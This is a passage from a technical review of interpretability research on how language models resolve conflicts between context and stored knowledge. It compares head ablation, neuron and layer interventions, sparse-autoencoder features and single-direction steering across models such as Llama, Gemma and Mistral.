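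Dotsinski and colleagues could not find comparably powerful heads in Llama 3.1 8B. Only one head strongly promoted the false answer, and switching it off had a mild effect. Strengthening the two heads that most favoured the true answer raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. We would expect this if the newer model spreads the work over more components. But about half of each answer's logit appeared only in the last layer, so the logit lens may have missed important heads.

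### Finding heads by path patching

Removing heads in groups has been more reliable than adjusting one or two. In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) first blocked parts of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J to see when information reaches the last position. The content of the question arrives first. Heads in the middle and late layers then bring in the stored answer, mostly from the country's name in the false sentence, and the context answer, from the false capital. Jin and colleagues concluded that the conflict arises when memory heads and context heads write different answers to the same position.

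They found these heads by path patching, a form of activation patching that isolates one head's direct effect:

1. Run the model on a conflict prompt, such as one that gives Rome as the capital of France, and record the output of every head.
2. Replace Rome with a meaningless placeholder, run the model again, and record the outputs a second time.
3. Return to the original prompt and hold every head at its output from step 1, except for the head under test. Give that head its output from step 2.
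4. Measure how much Rome's lead over Paris has changed.

The other heads stay fixed, so they cannot respond to the change and distort the measurement. The full method, PH3, ranks all the heads in this way and sets the outputs of a small percentage to zero. It removes heads that work against the stored answer to make a model use its stored knowledge, or heads that work against the context answer to make it follow the context.

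On questions about capitals, PH3 raised the average rate of stored answers in eight models from 49.7% to 93.7%. When used to favor the context instead, it raised the average rate of context answers from 50.3% to 88.8%. Plain instructions were much less reliable in these models, most of which had not been trained to follow instructions. Telling GPT-2 XL to use its own memory cut its rate of stored answers from 59.2% to 12.5%.

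PH3 chose the heads using only facts about capital cities, and removing them also affected answers about other kinds of fact, though often less. In GPT-2 XL, removing them raised the rate of stored answers to 97.9% on capitals, but only from 37.2% to 50.9% on a dataset about countries.

Jin and colleagues also tested GPT-2 XL on prompts that contained both a true and a false statement about a capital. The model gave the true answer 97.6% of the time. By blocking attention, they found that it mostly copied this answer from the prompt and no longer retrieved it from its weights. The model can therefore produce the same word through different heads, depending on what the prompt contains.

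Based on these results, Jin and colleagues suggest that memory heads and context heads may have mutually exclusive roles when context and stored knowledge conflict. They acknowledge that the heads may have other functions and that they did not examine how removing them affects the model's general abilities.

### Heads that change roles

Li and colleagues tested whether heads have exclusive roles by changing the strength of the conflict. In Gemma-2B, they removed heads one at a time while the prompt contained a single false sentence, and picked the four whose removal most increased the probability of the context answer. These are memory heads by the usual definition. When the false sentence was replaced with a false paragraph, two of the four still acted as memory heads, though less strongly, and the other two acted as context heads. Removing one of the latter two raised the context answer's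 probability by 0.13 with the single sentence but lowered it by 0.17 with the paragraph.

Li and colleagues conclude that one head can carry both sources at once, and they use a very small transformer to show how. It has two layers with one head in each, and it must learn both to recall facts and to repeat a token from earlier in the prompt. A single weight matrix in the second head can do both jobs, because it can be the sum of a part that turns a subject into its stored answer and a part that copies. When a prompt triggers both, the stored answer wins if

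exp(C₂) × C₄ > exp(C₁) × C₃

C₂ sets how strongly the head attends to the subject, and C₁ sets how strongly it attends to the token it could copy. C₄ sets how strongly the head writes the stored answer, and C₃ sets how strongly it writes the copied one. If C₃ and C₄ are equal, the answer whose source gets more attention wins. Li and colleagues also prove that ordinary training can produce such a head, under simplifying assumptions such as token vectors being at right angles to one another.

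The proof shows that a head can hold both sources, but the experiment on Gemma-2B is weaker evidence that its heads do. The experiment measured how removing a head affected the final answer, so a head could do the same thing in both cases while later layers used its output differently. Also, Gemma-2B almost never gives the stored answer after a fluent false passage, so nearly any damage to the model can make that answer more likely. Removing almost any attention or feed-forward block had this effect. Damage can't explain every result, though, because removing the two heads that kept their roles made the context answer more likely even with the long passage.

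The same study provides the clearest test of whether the effects of interventions add up. Li and colleagues ranked heads that each made the stored answer more likely when removed alone. With the long passage, removing the top head raised the stored answer's probability from 0.03 to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing ten raised it only to 0.14.

Effects on probability don't add up exactly even in a simple model, because probabilities depend nonlinearly on logits. That can explain shrinking gains, but not a fall. If each removal only raised the stored answer's logit relative to all the others, every extra removal would have made that answer more likely. Some of the heads must therefore have had different effects once others were gone.

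Their method, JuICE (short for "Just Run Twice"), is designed to avoid this problem. It first scores every head on just four examples and keeps only those that help, or at least do no harm, in every type of conflict. It then runs the model normally and saves those heads' outputs. During a second run, it adds copies of the saved outputs, scaled by a positive factor for some heads and a negative one for others.

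An example with invented numbers shows why two runs can help. Suppose an early head helps a later head find the token to copy, and the later head's output then puts the context answer 4 logits ahead. If we remove the early head, the later head can't find that token, so it retrieves the stored answer instead and puts it 3 logits ahead. Removing both heads loses this contribution, so neither answer leads. JuICE keeps the later head's new output and subtracts the output it had in the first run, which puts the stored answer 3 + 4 = 7 logits ahead.

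The table gives Gemma-2B's accuracy in recalling the true answer, averaged over six kinds of fact. The single-run version leaves out only the first, unmodified run.

| Method | No conflict | One false sentence | False paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
| Instruction to use memory | 78.1% | 29.6% | 10.5% |
| PH3 | 61.2% | 41.1% | 42.4% |
| JuICE, running once | 76.7% | 59.4% | 52.7% |
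| JuICE | 79.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% |

The second run added 16 to 21 points in the two kinds of conflict, which supports the claim that interventions interfere with one another. PH3 also made Gemma-2B worse at recalling facts when there was no conflict, so some of the heads it removed also helped with ordinary recall. PH3 did better in the other two models. With a single false sentence it nearly matched JuICE, but with a false paragraph it reached only 54.5% and 39.2%, compared with 83.0% and 84.7% for JuICE.

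The results in JuICE also imply that different kinds of fact share some heads, rather than each depending on its own set. Li and colleagues chose the heads using only facts about capitals, yet when the prompt contained a false paragraph, using the same heads raised Gemma-2B's accuracy on book authors from 0% to 68%.

### Neurons, feed-forward layers and features

Researchers have also tried to adjust units other than heads. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies neurons that write mostly in directions the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero, so direct logit attribution gives them a contribution close to zero. These neurons act through the rescaling step just before the unembedding, where they can shrink or enlarge all the logits together, making the model less or more certain. Researchers call them entropy neurons, after the standard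 measure of uncertainty.

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) argue in *Context Copying Modulation* that entropy neurons suppress copying from the context. In five models with up to 8 billion parameters, they fixed a few of these neurons in the last layer (12 of 8,192 in Phi-1.5) at their average activation. The source of the answer changed for only 0.1% to 1.0% of prompts, but this was a larger share than with at least 91% of random neuron sets of the same size.

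The clearest change was among answers that had matched neither source. In Llama-3-8B, 6.2% of these became context answers, compared with 0.2% for random neurons. The evidence for switches from one source to the other is much weaker. In three of the five models, stored answers turned into context answers no more often than with random neurons.

We should expect small effects here, because multiplying every logit by the same positive factor cannot change which one is highest. The neurons may well influence how confident a model is when it copies, but Tighidet and colleagues have not shown that the neurons do much to determine which source the model uses.

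Whole feed-forward layers are a more natural place to look for stored knowledge. *ParamMute* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured the share of active neurons in each feed-forward layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It used questions where the model's usual answer without a document contradicted accurate retrieved evidence, so the model's errors were real rather than constructed. Layers 20 to 29 were more active when the model's answer went against the evidence. ReDeEP, a method for detecting answers that retrieved text does not support, relies on a similar idea.

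ParamMute switches off eight of these layers and then fine-tunes the model to rely on the evidence. The following averages over six datasets show how much each step contributes:

| Version | Matches the evidence | Matches the stored answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model with evidence | 63.4% | 10.9% |
| Layers switched off, no fine-tuning | 68.6% | 6.3% |
| Fine-tuning only | 69.5% | 7.0% |
| Both | 69.5% | 6.2% |

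Each step works by itself, but doing both is barely better than fine-tuning alone. The choice of layers also matters less than the method's name suggests. With fine-tuning, switching off eight random layers still gave answers that matched the evidence 67.7% of the time.

To show that the layers cause errors, Huang and colleagues report that switching them off made the incorrect stored answers less likely than in the intact model. But switching them off also made the correct answers less likely. With the evidence in the prompt, the model's perplexity on the correct answers rose from 7.35 to 46.89. Perplexity is higher when the model assigns a text a lower probability. These layers evidently help the model read the evidence as well as recall facts.

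Some researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for units that are smaller than a layer but don't match individual neurons or heads. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that converts a hidden state into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the hidden state from that list. Each number gives the strength of one feature, a direction that ideally corresponds to a single recognisable idea.

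Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, used these features in a method called SpARE. They collected hidden states from questions where the context conflicted with the model's stored knowledge, and sorted them by which source the model had followed. They then chose the features whose strength gave the most information about that choice. Some were stronger when the model followed the context, and others when it used stored knowledge.

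To make the model use stored knowledge, SpARE removes context features and strengthens stored-knowledge features, without going beyond their usual levels. Suppose a context feature has a strength of 2 and averages 3 when the model follows the context. SpARE subtracts 2, which brings it to 0. If a stored-knowledge feature has a strength of 1 and averages 4 when the model uses stored knowledge, SpARE adds 3. It then converts these changes into a vector, multiplies the vector by a chosen factor and adds the result to the hidden state.

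In Gemma-2-9B, SpARE changed fewer than 0.05% of the autoencoder's features in six layers. Across the models and datasets tested, it beat earlier ways of editing hidden states by about 10% and methods that adjust output probabilities by about 15%. But the features leave out a lot that the model needs. Accuracy fell almost to zero when Zhao and colleagues replaced the hidden state with the autoencoder's edited reconstruction.

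*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found on several text-generation tasks that ranking features one at a time, as SpARE does, misses useful ones. Adding lower-ranked features that resemble the selected ones improved steering. This fits the view that many units contribute, but it also suggests that some of them are slight variants of one another.

### How well the predictions hold

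Removing one head can have a large effect, but not reliably. One head in Pythia-1.4B and two in GPT-2 small had very large effects on the prompts that researchers used to find them, but they failed when the kind of fact changed. Similar methods found no equally powerful heads in Llama 3.1 8B. A model can also compensate for a missing part. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, describe neurons near the end of the network that lower the probability of particular tokens, and link them to earlier evidence of such self-repair. A component may therefore matter in normal use even if removing it changes little.

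The evidence that interventions interact is stronger, especially the fall in the stored answer's probability when Li and colleagues removed more heads. But this doesn't rule out a single place in the model that determines which answer it gives. Suppose ten heads all feed one signal, and later layers produce the answer from the context whenever that signal is strong enough. Removing one head might then do nothing, while removing three might reverse the answer. Removing all ten might also damage something else that the answer depends on. These results would resemble those from Gemma-2B.

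Counting the heads that matter cannot show whether their outputs share a direction that later layers use to choose between context and stored knowledge, because all heads write to the same residual stream. SpARE does not settle this either, because it combines all its feature changes into one vector before adding it to the hidden state.

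## The view that one direction selects the source

If many heads feed one signal that selects the source of the answer, each head affects that choice only through the signal. In the simplest version of this view, the signal is a single number, the component of a hidden state along one direction. An experimenter who knew the direction could then change the source by changing that number, whatever the question was about.

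Minder and colleagues made the main case for this view. They looked for what determines whether the model answers from the context or from stored knowledge, while earlier studies had looked for heads that promote one answer or the other.

### Telling the model which source to use

A model that answers "London" may not know about Paris, so researchers can study the choice between context and stored knowledge only in a model that can give either answer. Minder and colleagues therefore told the model in each prompt either to follow the context or to ignore it. They also tried a numerical instruction, "Context weight: 0" or "Context weight: 1".

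Their score is pair accuracy, the share of questions that a model answers correctly under both instructions. A model that always follows the passage gets half of the individual answers right, but its pair accuracy is zero.

Minder and colleagues took most of their questions from Fakepedia. For harder tests, they used its two-step version and arithmetic problems in which the context redefines a number. For example, (5 + 1) / 2 is 3, but it becomes 5 if the context says that 5 = 9.

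Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the version Meta trained to follow instructions, had a pair accuracy of only 45% on Fakepedia. Ten worked examples in the prompt raised this to 92%, and fine-tuning on 2,048 examples raised it to 95%. Minder and colleagues looked for the switch in the fine-tuned model, which performed the task best.

### Where the instruction takes effect

They searched by activation patching, replacing only the outputs of attention blocks at the last position. A model with 32 layers has more than four billion possible sets of layers to patch, so they narrowed the choice step by step:

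1. Patch the first layer, then the first two, and so on, until the source run's answer reaches a probability of 88% somewhere in the network.
2. Drop layers from the start of this range for as long as the answer stays that probable.
3. If later layers push the answer back down, patch those layers too, until the answer leads its rival by 30 percentage points at the output.

They used a Patchscope instead of the logit lens to read the answer at intermediate layers. A Patchscope inserts a hidden state into another prompt, written so that the model will repeat the word the hidden state represents.

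When the two runs differed only in the instruction, patching layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer in either direction. The results suggest that these layers bring in the instruction, which later layers then act on, rather than the answer itself. When Minder and colleagues patched a run told to ignore the passage so that it followed the passage instead, the context answer stayed improbable until after layer 24. If the patched layers had copied "London" from the passage, it should have become probable much earlier.

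Minder and colleagues then looked for the layers that bring in each answer. Layers 15 to 21 together with layer 24 were enough for the stored answer. Either layers 15 to 25 together with layer 30, or layers 24 to 31, were enough for the context answer. They could not switch either answer without layer 24, so they suggest that this layer loads one answer or the other, depending on the instruction. The stages overlap, though, because the stored answer starts to arrive at layer 15, while the model is still taking in the instruction.

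### Learning the direction

Patching five layers of attention output replaces far more than one number. To find out whether one number would do, Minder and colleagues took the hidden state after layer 16 and learned a single direction u, with projection matrix P = uuᵀ. They gave each target run the source run's component along u:

h̃(target) = (I − P) h(target) + P h(source)

They froze the model's weights and adjusted only the 4,096 numbers in u, so as to minimise the average of

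−log p(source answer | patched target run)

This quantity is small when the patched run gives the source run's answer with high probability. Suppose the target prompt says to follow the passage and the source prompt says to ignore it. Training then favours a u for which swapping the component along u changes the answer from London to Paris. A direction that encoded the passage's topic would not help, because both prompts contain the same passage.

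For steering, Minder and colleagues removed both the source run and the instruction. They simply set the component to a fixed value, c:

h̃ = (I − P) h + cu

They used c = +6 for the context answer and c = −6 for the stored one. In the earlier two-dimensional example, removing the hidden state (2, 1)'s component along the direction (0.6, 0.8) left a remainder of (0.8, −0.6). Setting that component to +6 gives (4.4, 4.2), and setting it to −6 gives (−2.8, −5.4).

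These two values are the same for every question, so they can't encode an answer such as "London" or "Paris". The model still has to get the answer from the passage or its weights. This is the strongest reason to think of the direction as a switch rather than a place where the model stores the answer.

### How well the switch works

The table shows pair accuracy on Fakepedia for six versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The base model was trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Minder and colleagues learned the direction from the model in the first row and applied it unchanged to the others.

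| Version | Written instruction | Steering, no instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct, fine-tuned | 95% | 83% |
| Instruct, ten examples in the prompt | 92% | 83% |
| Instruct, neither | 45% | 73% |
| Base, fine-tuned | 83% | 20% |
| Base, ten examples in the prompt | 25% | 88% |
| Base, neither | 0% | 0% |

The 73% in the third row is the most impressive result, because that model had never trained on the task and changing one number controlled it better than a written instruction did. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have taught the model to use a switch that already existed. The result for the base model with ten examples also supports this.

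The two failures mean different things. Without examples, the base model also scored zero under the instruction, probably because it couldn't do the task in the prompts' conversational format. Once it had seen examples, the same model had the highest steered score of all, so it evidently had the direction.

The fine-tuned base model is harder to explain, because it chose correctly between the sources 83% of the time when instructed, yet setting the component mostly failed to control which one it used. Minder and colleagues suggest this happened because its weights had moved furthest from those of the model in which they learned the direction. If so, ordinary fine-tuning can greatly weaken this means of control while leaving a model able to select a source.

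The direction also worked on other kinds of question. On the two-step version of Fakepedia, steering raised the untuned instruct model from 35% to 69%. On arithmetic, the same model rose from 31% to 41%, but the fine-tuned model did worse with steering (37%) than with the instruction (53%). Minder and colleagues note that both fine-tuning and steering work better when the model can copy the answer from the context than when it has to use the context in a further calculation.

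They repeated the procedure in two other model families, learning a new direction in each. In the untuned instruct models, steering raised pair accuracy from 11% to 72% in Mistral-7B and from 44% to 60% in Gemma-2-9B. But in the fine-tuned Gemma model, where they had learned the direction, steering reached only 48%, compared with 84% for the instruction. In Mistral, steering failed completely on arithmetic.

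Minder and colleagues also report evidence that involves no steering. For twelve set-ups of Llama (the six in the table, each with both forms of instruction), they measured the gap between the average components along u under the two instructions. The size of this gap had a correlation of 0.908 with pair accuracy, and the correlations for Mistral and Gemma were 0.871 and 0.975. We would expect this if models do the task by setting the component along u, but also if the component only reflected which instruction the model had understood, so the causal claim depends on the steering results.

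Those results also have a weakness, because settings of +6 and −6 are well outside the component's range in Llama's normal runs, which was roughly −3 to 2. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, 2026) avoided this problem by swapping only values that occur naturally, along a direction for how authoritative a claim sounds. The swaps shifted source selection substantially within a task, but the direction transferred poorly to other tasks.

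### A direction from two averages

The method of Minder and colleagues needs a model that can follow the instruction, as well as a training run to find u. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, obtained a direction by subtraction. They ran the model on each question twice, once alone and once after a passage with a false answer. They used only questions that the model answered correctly by itself, in four rewordings as well as the original, and answered falsely after the passage. They then averaged the last position's hidden states over each kind of prompt and took the difference:

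v = average without passage − average with conflicting passage

If the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 2), then v would be (2, −1). Researchers call this a difference of means. To steer, Lou and colleagues add a multiple of v to the hidden state at the last position of a conflict prompt:

h′ = h + αv

Adding αv should move the model toward its stored answer when α is positive and toward the passage when α is negative. This shifts every prompt's component along the direction by the same amount, so prompts that started with different components still have different ones. Minder and colleagues instead set this component to the same value for every prompt.

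Lou and colleagues chose the layer where the cosine similarity between the two averages was lowest, rather than testing which layer steered best. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They excluded the final layer, where a difference may reflect only the word the model is about to produce. The chosen layers were 10 in Llama-3.1-8B, 16 in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, and 21 in Qwen3-8B. Layer 10 comes before the layers where Minder and colleagues saw the instruction take effect in Llama, so the two methods may act on different stages.

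The table shows how often each model gave only the stored answer or only the context answer on NQ-Swap. Outputs with both answers or neither lower both rates.

| Model | Stored answer: unsteered | Steered toward it | Context answer: unsteered | Steered toward it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7% | 56.8% | 49.4% | 55.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.5% | 54.6% | 36.7% | 56.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32.8% | 80.9% | 52.6% | 65.4% |
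| Mistral-7B | 42.2% | 59.0% | 45.8% | 60.2% |

Lou and colleagues' direction works both ways in all four models, though the size of the effect varies widely. A direction they built from a random split of the data had almost no effect. The first direction also beat that of Minder and colleagues in every column of this test. The results don't show whether those two directions point the same way.

Methods that act on many components did about as well. JuICE, Li and colleagues' method of running the model twice, raised the rate of stored answers to 53.4% in Llama and 78.4% in Gemma. SpARE, Zhao and colleagues' sparse-autoencoder method, reached 58.7% and 77.3%. A single direction is much simpler than either, but its scores alone are not evidence for the one-direction view over the many-component view.

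The vector's effect also depends on where in the layer it is added. Lou and colleagues normally add it after the feed-forward block. When they instead added it between the attention and feed-forward blocks, using a vector computed at that point, the steered rate of stored answers fell from 80.9% to 33.8% in Gemma but rose from 54.6% to 62.4% in Qwen3.

The overall rates change smoothly as α changes, and individual answers often pass through a mixture of the two sources. When Llama was given a passage with the date 1999 and asked when the Ninja Turtles first came out, it initially answered "1999". With some steering, it wrote that the first comic appeared in 1984, not 1999, and with more it answered "1984". A single number can place the middle answer between the two sources, but cannot show whether it drew heavily on both or only a little on each. Steering failed on some questions. After a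 passage that placed the George V Coast in Africa, Llama still answered "Africa" when α reached 3, and never answered "Antarctica".

### Whether the direction only detects a passage

A direction found this way might represent the presence of a passage rather than the choice between sources. Only one of the two prompts contains a passage, so they also differ in length and topic.

Lou and colleagues tested this by building two more directions in the same way. They compared having no passage with having a passage that supported the correct answer, and then with having an irrelevant passage. If conflict is what matters, these directions should steer poorly. For four datasets, the table shows the share of answers that came from the intended source without steering, and the change in percentage points with each direction. MacNoise contains altered retrieved passages. MemoTrap gives instructions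 that conflict with a familiar phrase, such as asking for a quotation that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy".

| Steering toward | Dataset | Unsteered | Change with conflicting passage | Change with supporting passage | Change with irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answer | ParaConflict | 15.9% | +70.6 | +56.7 | +58.1 |
| | MacNoise | 46.2% | +27.3 | +20.9 | +15.9 |
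| | MemoTrap | 67.1% | +17.0 | +4.6 | +8.2 |
| | CounterFact | 36.0% | +18.4 | +10.1 | +13.1 |
| Context answer | ParaConflict | 81.7% | +14.8 | +2.7 | +1.5 |
| | MacNoise | 27.4% | +17.1 | +3.8 | +6.6 |
| | MemoTrap | 29.7% | +27.3 | +20.2 | +17.8 |
| | CounterFact | 60.8% | +3.3 | −3.2 | −5.7 |

The direction from conflicting passages performs best in every row, so Lou and colleagues are right that it captures something more than the presence of text. But the objection largely holds for steering toward stored knowledge. On ParaConflict, the direction from irrelevant passages produced a gain of 58 points, compared with 71 for the direction from conflicting passages, so most of the effect doesn't require conflict in the prompts used to find the direction. The evidence for something specific to conflict is stronger when steering toward the context, where the other two directions did little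 on ParaConflict and made results worse on CounterFact.

The directions themselves are also very similar, with cosine similarities of 0.875 to 0.899, or angles of 26 to 29 degrees. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would almost always be close to 90 degrees apart. A better test would compare a prompt whose passage supports the stored answer with one whose passage contradicts it. Lou and colleagues define such a contrast in their list of prompts, but their table of controls covers only directions that start from a prompt with no passage.

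Anand, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *ContextFocus*, provide part of the missing comparison. Their method also uses a difference of means, but one of the prompts contains both a passage and an instruction to rely on it, and the other contains only the question. To see which addition mattered, they built three vectors from NQ-Swap. Here h(·) is the average hidden state for a prompt with the contents in brackets:

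- passage vector = h(passage, question) − h(question)
- instruction vector = h(instruction, passage, question) − h(passage, question)
- combined vector = h(instruction, passage, question) − h(question)

The objection does not apply to the instruction vector, because both of its prompts contain the passage. In Llama-3.1-8B, the instruction vector raised the rate of answers that followed the context from 55.5% to 64.0%, compared with 67.0% for the passage vector and 75.4% for the combined vector.

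The combined vector is the sum of the other two, since h(passage, question) cancels. The gains also nearly add up, with 11.5 points from the passage and 8.5 from the instruction, compared with 19.9 from both. A vector that steers well can therefore combine several differences between prompts, and its success does not show that the model uses that combination as a single quantity. The pairs that Minder and colleagues used have less of this problem because only the instruction differs.

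### Other datasets and other tasks

If the direction is a general switch, it should work on data that wasn't used to find it. Lou and colleagues applied the direction and steering strengths they had chosen on NQ-Swap to other datasets. In Llama, the share of stored answers on ParaConflict rose from 15.8% to 83.9%, and steering the other way raised the share of context answers from 81.4% to 90.8%. On CounterFact, the same direction had little effect, raising stored answers from 35.7% to 38.9% and context answers from 60.0% to 60.7%.

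The direction did transfer to CounterFact in Gemma, where it raised stored answers from 48.0% to 76.8% and context answers from 48.1% to 73.3%. In Qwen3, ParaConflict was the harder dataset, and stored answers rose only from 2.4% to 27.4%. Transfer evidently depends on the combination of model and dataset.

A separate check of steering strength in Llama suggests that some of the gains in transfer may be smaller than they look. On MacNoise, Lou and colleagues report stored answers in 46.7% of 1,047 valid outputs without steering and 72.4% of 749 valid outputs with it, which is a rise from about 489 stored answers to about 542. At a slightly higher strength, only 159 outputs were valid. The number of stored answers rose much more on ParaConflict, from about 272 to 1,444, and fell slightly on CounterFact. The main transfer results for MacNoise and CounterFact are lower than the percentages in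 this check, so the two analyses may treat invalid outputs differently.

Steering also has a cost when there is no conflict. Lou and colleagues took questions that the model answered correctly with no misleading context and applied the same vectors:

| Dataset | Unsteered | Steered toward stored knowledge | Steered toward context |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaConflict | 100% | 98.0% | 85.5% |
| MacNoise | 100% | 80.8% | 86.7% |
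| MemoTrap | 100% | 84.2% | 91.1% |
| CounterFact | 100% | 88.8% | 91.7% |

Steering the model toward context when there was none predictably reduced its accuracy. More surprisingly, steering it toward stored knowledge also made it worse at recalling what it had stored, and reduced accuracy more than steering toward context did on three of the four datasets. A vector that only switched between sources would not do this, so this one must also disturb something that ordinary recall needs.

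Lou and colleagues went on to test seven benchmarks with longer or more realistic prompts, still using the NQ-Swap direction. Llama's results were:

| Kind of task | Benchmark | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved documents | RGB | 62.0% | 82.0% |
| | CRAG | 23.7% | 25.8% |
| Memory of earlier conversation | LoCoMo | 8.5% | 13.2% |
| | LoCoMo-Plus | 32.7% | 36.7% |
| | LongMemEval | 43.2% | 45.4% |
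| Following rules | IFEval | 33.6% | 35.0% |
| | FollowBench | 14.5% | 14.9% |

The scores rose on every benchmark, both in Llama and in the other three models. Llama's large gain was on RGB, which is in effect another conflict dataset. Its 100 questions come with documents that support a false answer, and the model earns credit for repeating that answer. Most of Llama's other gains were a few points or less. The largest gain outside RGB was in Qwen3, which rose from 28.2% to 45.4% on LoCoMo-Plus.

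Lou and colleagues conclude that the direction reflects a general preference for information in the prompt. The gains on memory tasks fit this conclusion, since a model can't have learned an invented conversation in training. But all their examples of improved answers use positive values of α, which move the model away from the prompt in the rest of the paper. Unless the sign changed between experiments, these improvements need another explanation.

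### Steering in practice

Someone who only wants a model to follow its documents may not need to know what the direction represents. Anand and colleagues designed ContextFocus for this purpose. They computed their combined vector from 1,501 examples and, at a single layer, added twice that vector at every position after the prompt. On single-step questions from ConFiQA, a conflict dataset, this raised the share of Llama-3.1-8B's answers that followed the context from 35.3% to 70.9%.

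Rewording the prompt to attribute the passage to a person and ask for that person's opinion did almost as well, at 70.4%, and combining it with steering reached 77.5%. But steering alone did better than the combination on questions that needed several steps.

The vector is effective only up to a certain strength. When Anand and colleagues raised its multiplier from 2 to 4 in a test on 1,000 single-step questions, the rate of context answers fell from 70.8% to 24.3%, and more than half of the outputs contained noticeable repetition.

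It is also possible to control the source with one number and no direction at all. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models*, fine-tuned two small models, one to follow the context and the other to follow its stored knowledge. Their method, CSKS, runs both alongside a large model and adjusts the large model's score for each possible next token:

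new score = large model's score + α × (context model's score − stored-knowledge model's score)

Suppose the large model gives Paris 12 and London 11. The small context model gives them 4 and 9, and the small stored-knowledge model gives them 8 and 5. Subtracting the stored-knowledge scores from the context scores gives −4 for Paris and +4 for London. With α = 0.5, half of each difference is added to the large model's scores, which become 10 and 13, so London now scores higher. A negative α would instead raise Paris's score and lower London's.

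CSKS raised the score for following the context from 38.1 to 66.7 in Llama-3-70B and from 42.6 to 89.3 in Qwen2.5-72B, in a test where models chose between the two answers and harder conflicts earned more credit. It did so without changing any of the large model's hidden states. Smooth control of a model's answers through one number is therefore weak evidence that the model contains such a number. The case for an internal switch depends much more on the experiments in which Minder and colleagues changed one component of the hidden state and left the rest unchanged.

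## The view that each source has its own direction

A scale from context to stored knowledge works for the question about the capital of France, where the model answers either London or Paris. It works less well for the question about Ana, which requires a lot from both sources, because a point in the middle of the scale could mean that the model used a lot of both or little of either.

Islam and colleagues want to measure how much context and stored knowledge each add to the explanations that models write along with their answers. They argue that earlier work reduced the relation between the two sources to a choice between two options, so it could not describe cases where the sources support or complete each other. They instead give each source its own direction. A hidden state then has one component for context and another for stored knowledge, and both can be large at once.

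### Why one number cannot give two contributions

Islam and colleagues state the problem as a theorem. Suppose that a hidden state has the form

h = c·u_c + s·u_s + ξ

Here u_c and u_s are perpendicular directions for context and stored knowledge, c and s are the contributions of the two sources, and ξ is everything else in the hidden state, at right angles to both directions. A probe that measures h along a single direction v in the same plane gives

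reading = c(v · u_c) + s(v · u_s)

According to the theorem, this reading does not determine c and s. Suppose v = (1, −1)/√2, with components listed along u_c and then u_s. If context contributes 3 and stored knowledge contributes 1, the reading is (3 − 1)/√2, or about 1.41. If they contribute 5 and 3, the reading is (5 − 3)/√2, which is the same. Measuring along u_c and u_s separately would distinguish the two cases.

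The general proof works the same way. Let a = v · u_c and b = v · u_s. Adding any amount δ to c raises the reading by aδ, and subtracting (a/b)δ from s lowers it by aδ, so infinitely many pairs of c and s give the same reading. In the example, a/b is −1 and δ is 2, so both contributions rise by 2. If b is zero, a/b is undefined, but then v points along u_c and the reading contains no information about s.

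The theorem is correct, but it amounts to the fact that one equation cannot determine two unknowns. It assumes that the hidden state contains two separate contributions, so it cannot be used to show that real models work this way. The reading still gives the difference between the contributions, which is 2 in both cases, and that difference may be all a model needs to choose between London and Paris. The theorem is therefore compatible with the switch that Minder and colleagues found, and it only limits what we can learn from the switch about how much each source contributed.

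### Learning a direction for each source

To find the two directions, Islam and colleagues ran each question with three instructions: consider only the context, ignore the context, and consider the context. They treat the third as an instruction to use both sources, although it doesn't mention stored knowledge. Every prompt begins with a system message telling the model to consider the context, even when the instruction that follows is to ignore it.

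The method then has four steps:

1. **Find the layers.** Patch between the "both" run and each single-source run, using a search like that of Minder and colleagues. In Llama-3.1-8B, layers 13 to 18 mattered for stored knowledge and layers 15 to 17 for context. Learn the directions in layers that both searches identify.
2. **Learn the directions in turn.** Swap only the component along u_s between two runs, and adjust u_s so that the answer matching the new component becomes more probable. Do the same for u_c with the context answer. Keep the two directions at right angles throughout.
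3. **Label them.** Check which direction has the larger component when the model answers from stored knowledge, and which has the larger component when it answers from context.
4. **Score an answer.** Project the hidden state at the answer token onto each direction and use the absolute size of each projection.

Suppose a hidden state has a context component of 5 and a stored-knowledge component of 1, and the hidden state from another run has components of 2 and 4. Replacing only the first state's stored-knowledge component with the second's gives 5 and 4. A single direction that runs from one source to the other cannot represent a state in which both components are large.

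Training each direction with its own swap matters because a plane has no natural axes. A hidden state with components of 3 and 1 along one pair of directions has components of 2.83 and −1.41 if the pair is rotated by 45 degrees within the plane. Both pairs span the same plane, so finding a good plane is not enough to measure each source's contribution. The labelling step could also fail if one direction had the larger component under both instructions. Islam and colleagues say this will not happen if training converges well.

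Scoring by absolute size also assumes that each new direction measures how strongly the model uses one source, whatever the sign. Components of +3 and −3 count as equally large contributions. In the experiments of Minder and colleagues, by contrast, opposite signs produced answers from different sources.

### What the components show at the answer

Islam and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B on four datasets: the single-step and two-step versions of Fakepedia; StrategyQA, whose questions need several unstated reasoning steps; and OpenBookQA, whose science questions draw on common knowledge. They learned the pair of directions on OpenBookQA and kept it fixed for the other three datasets.

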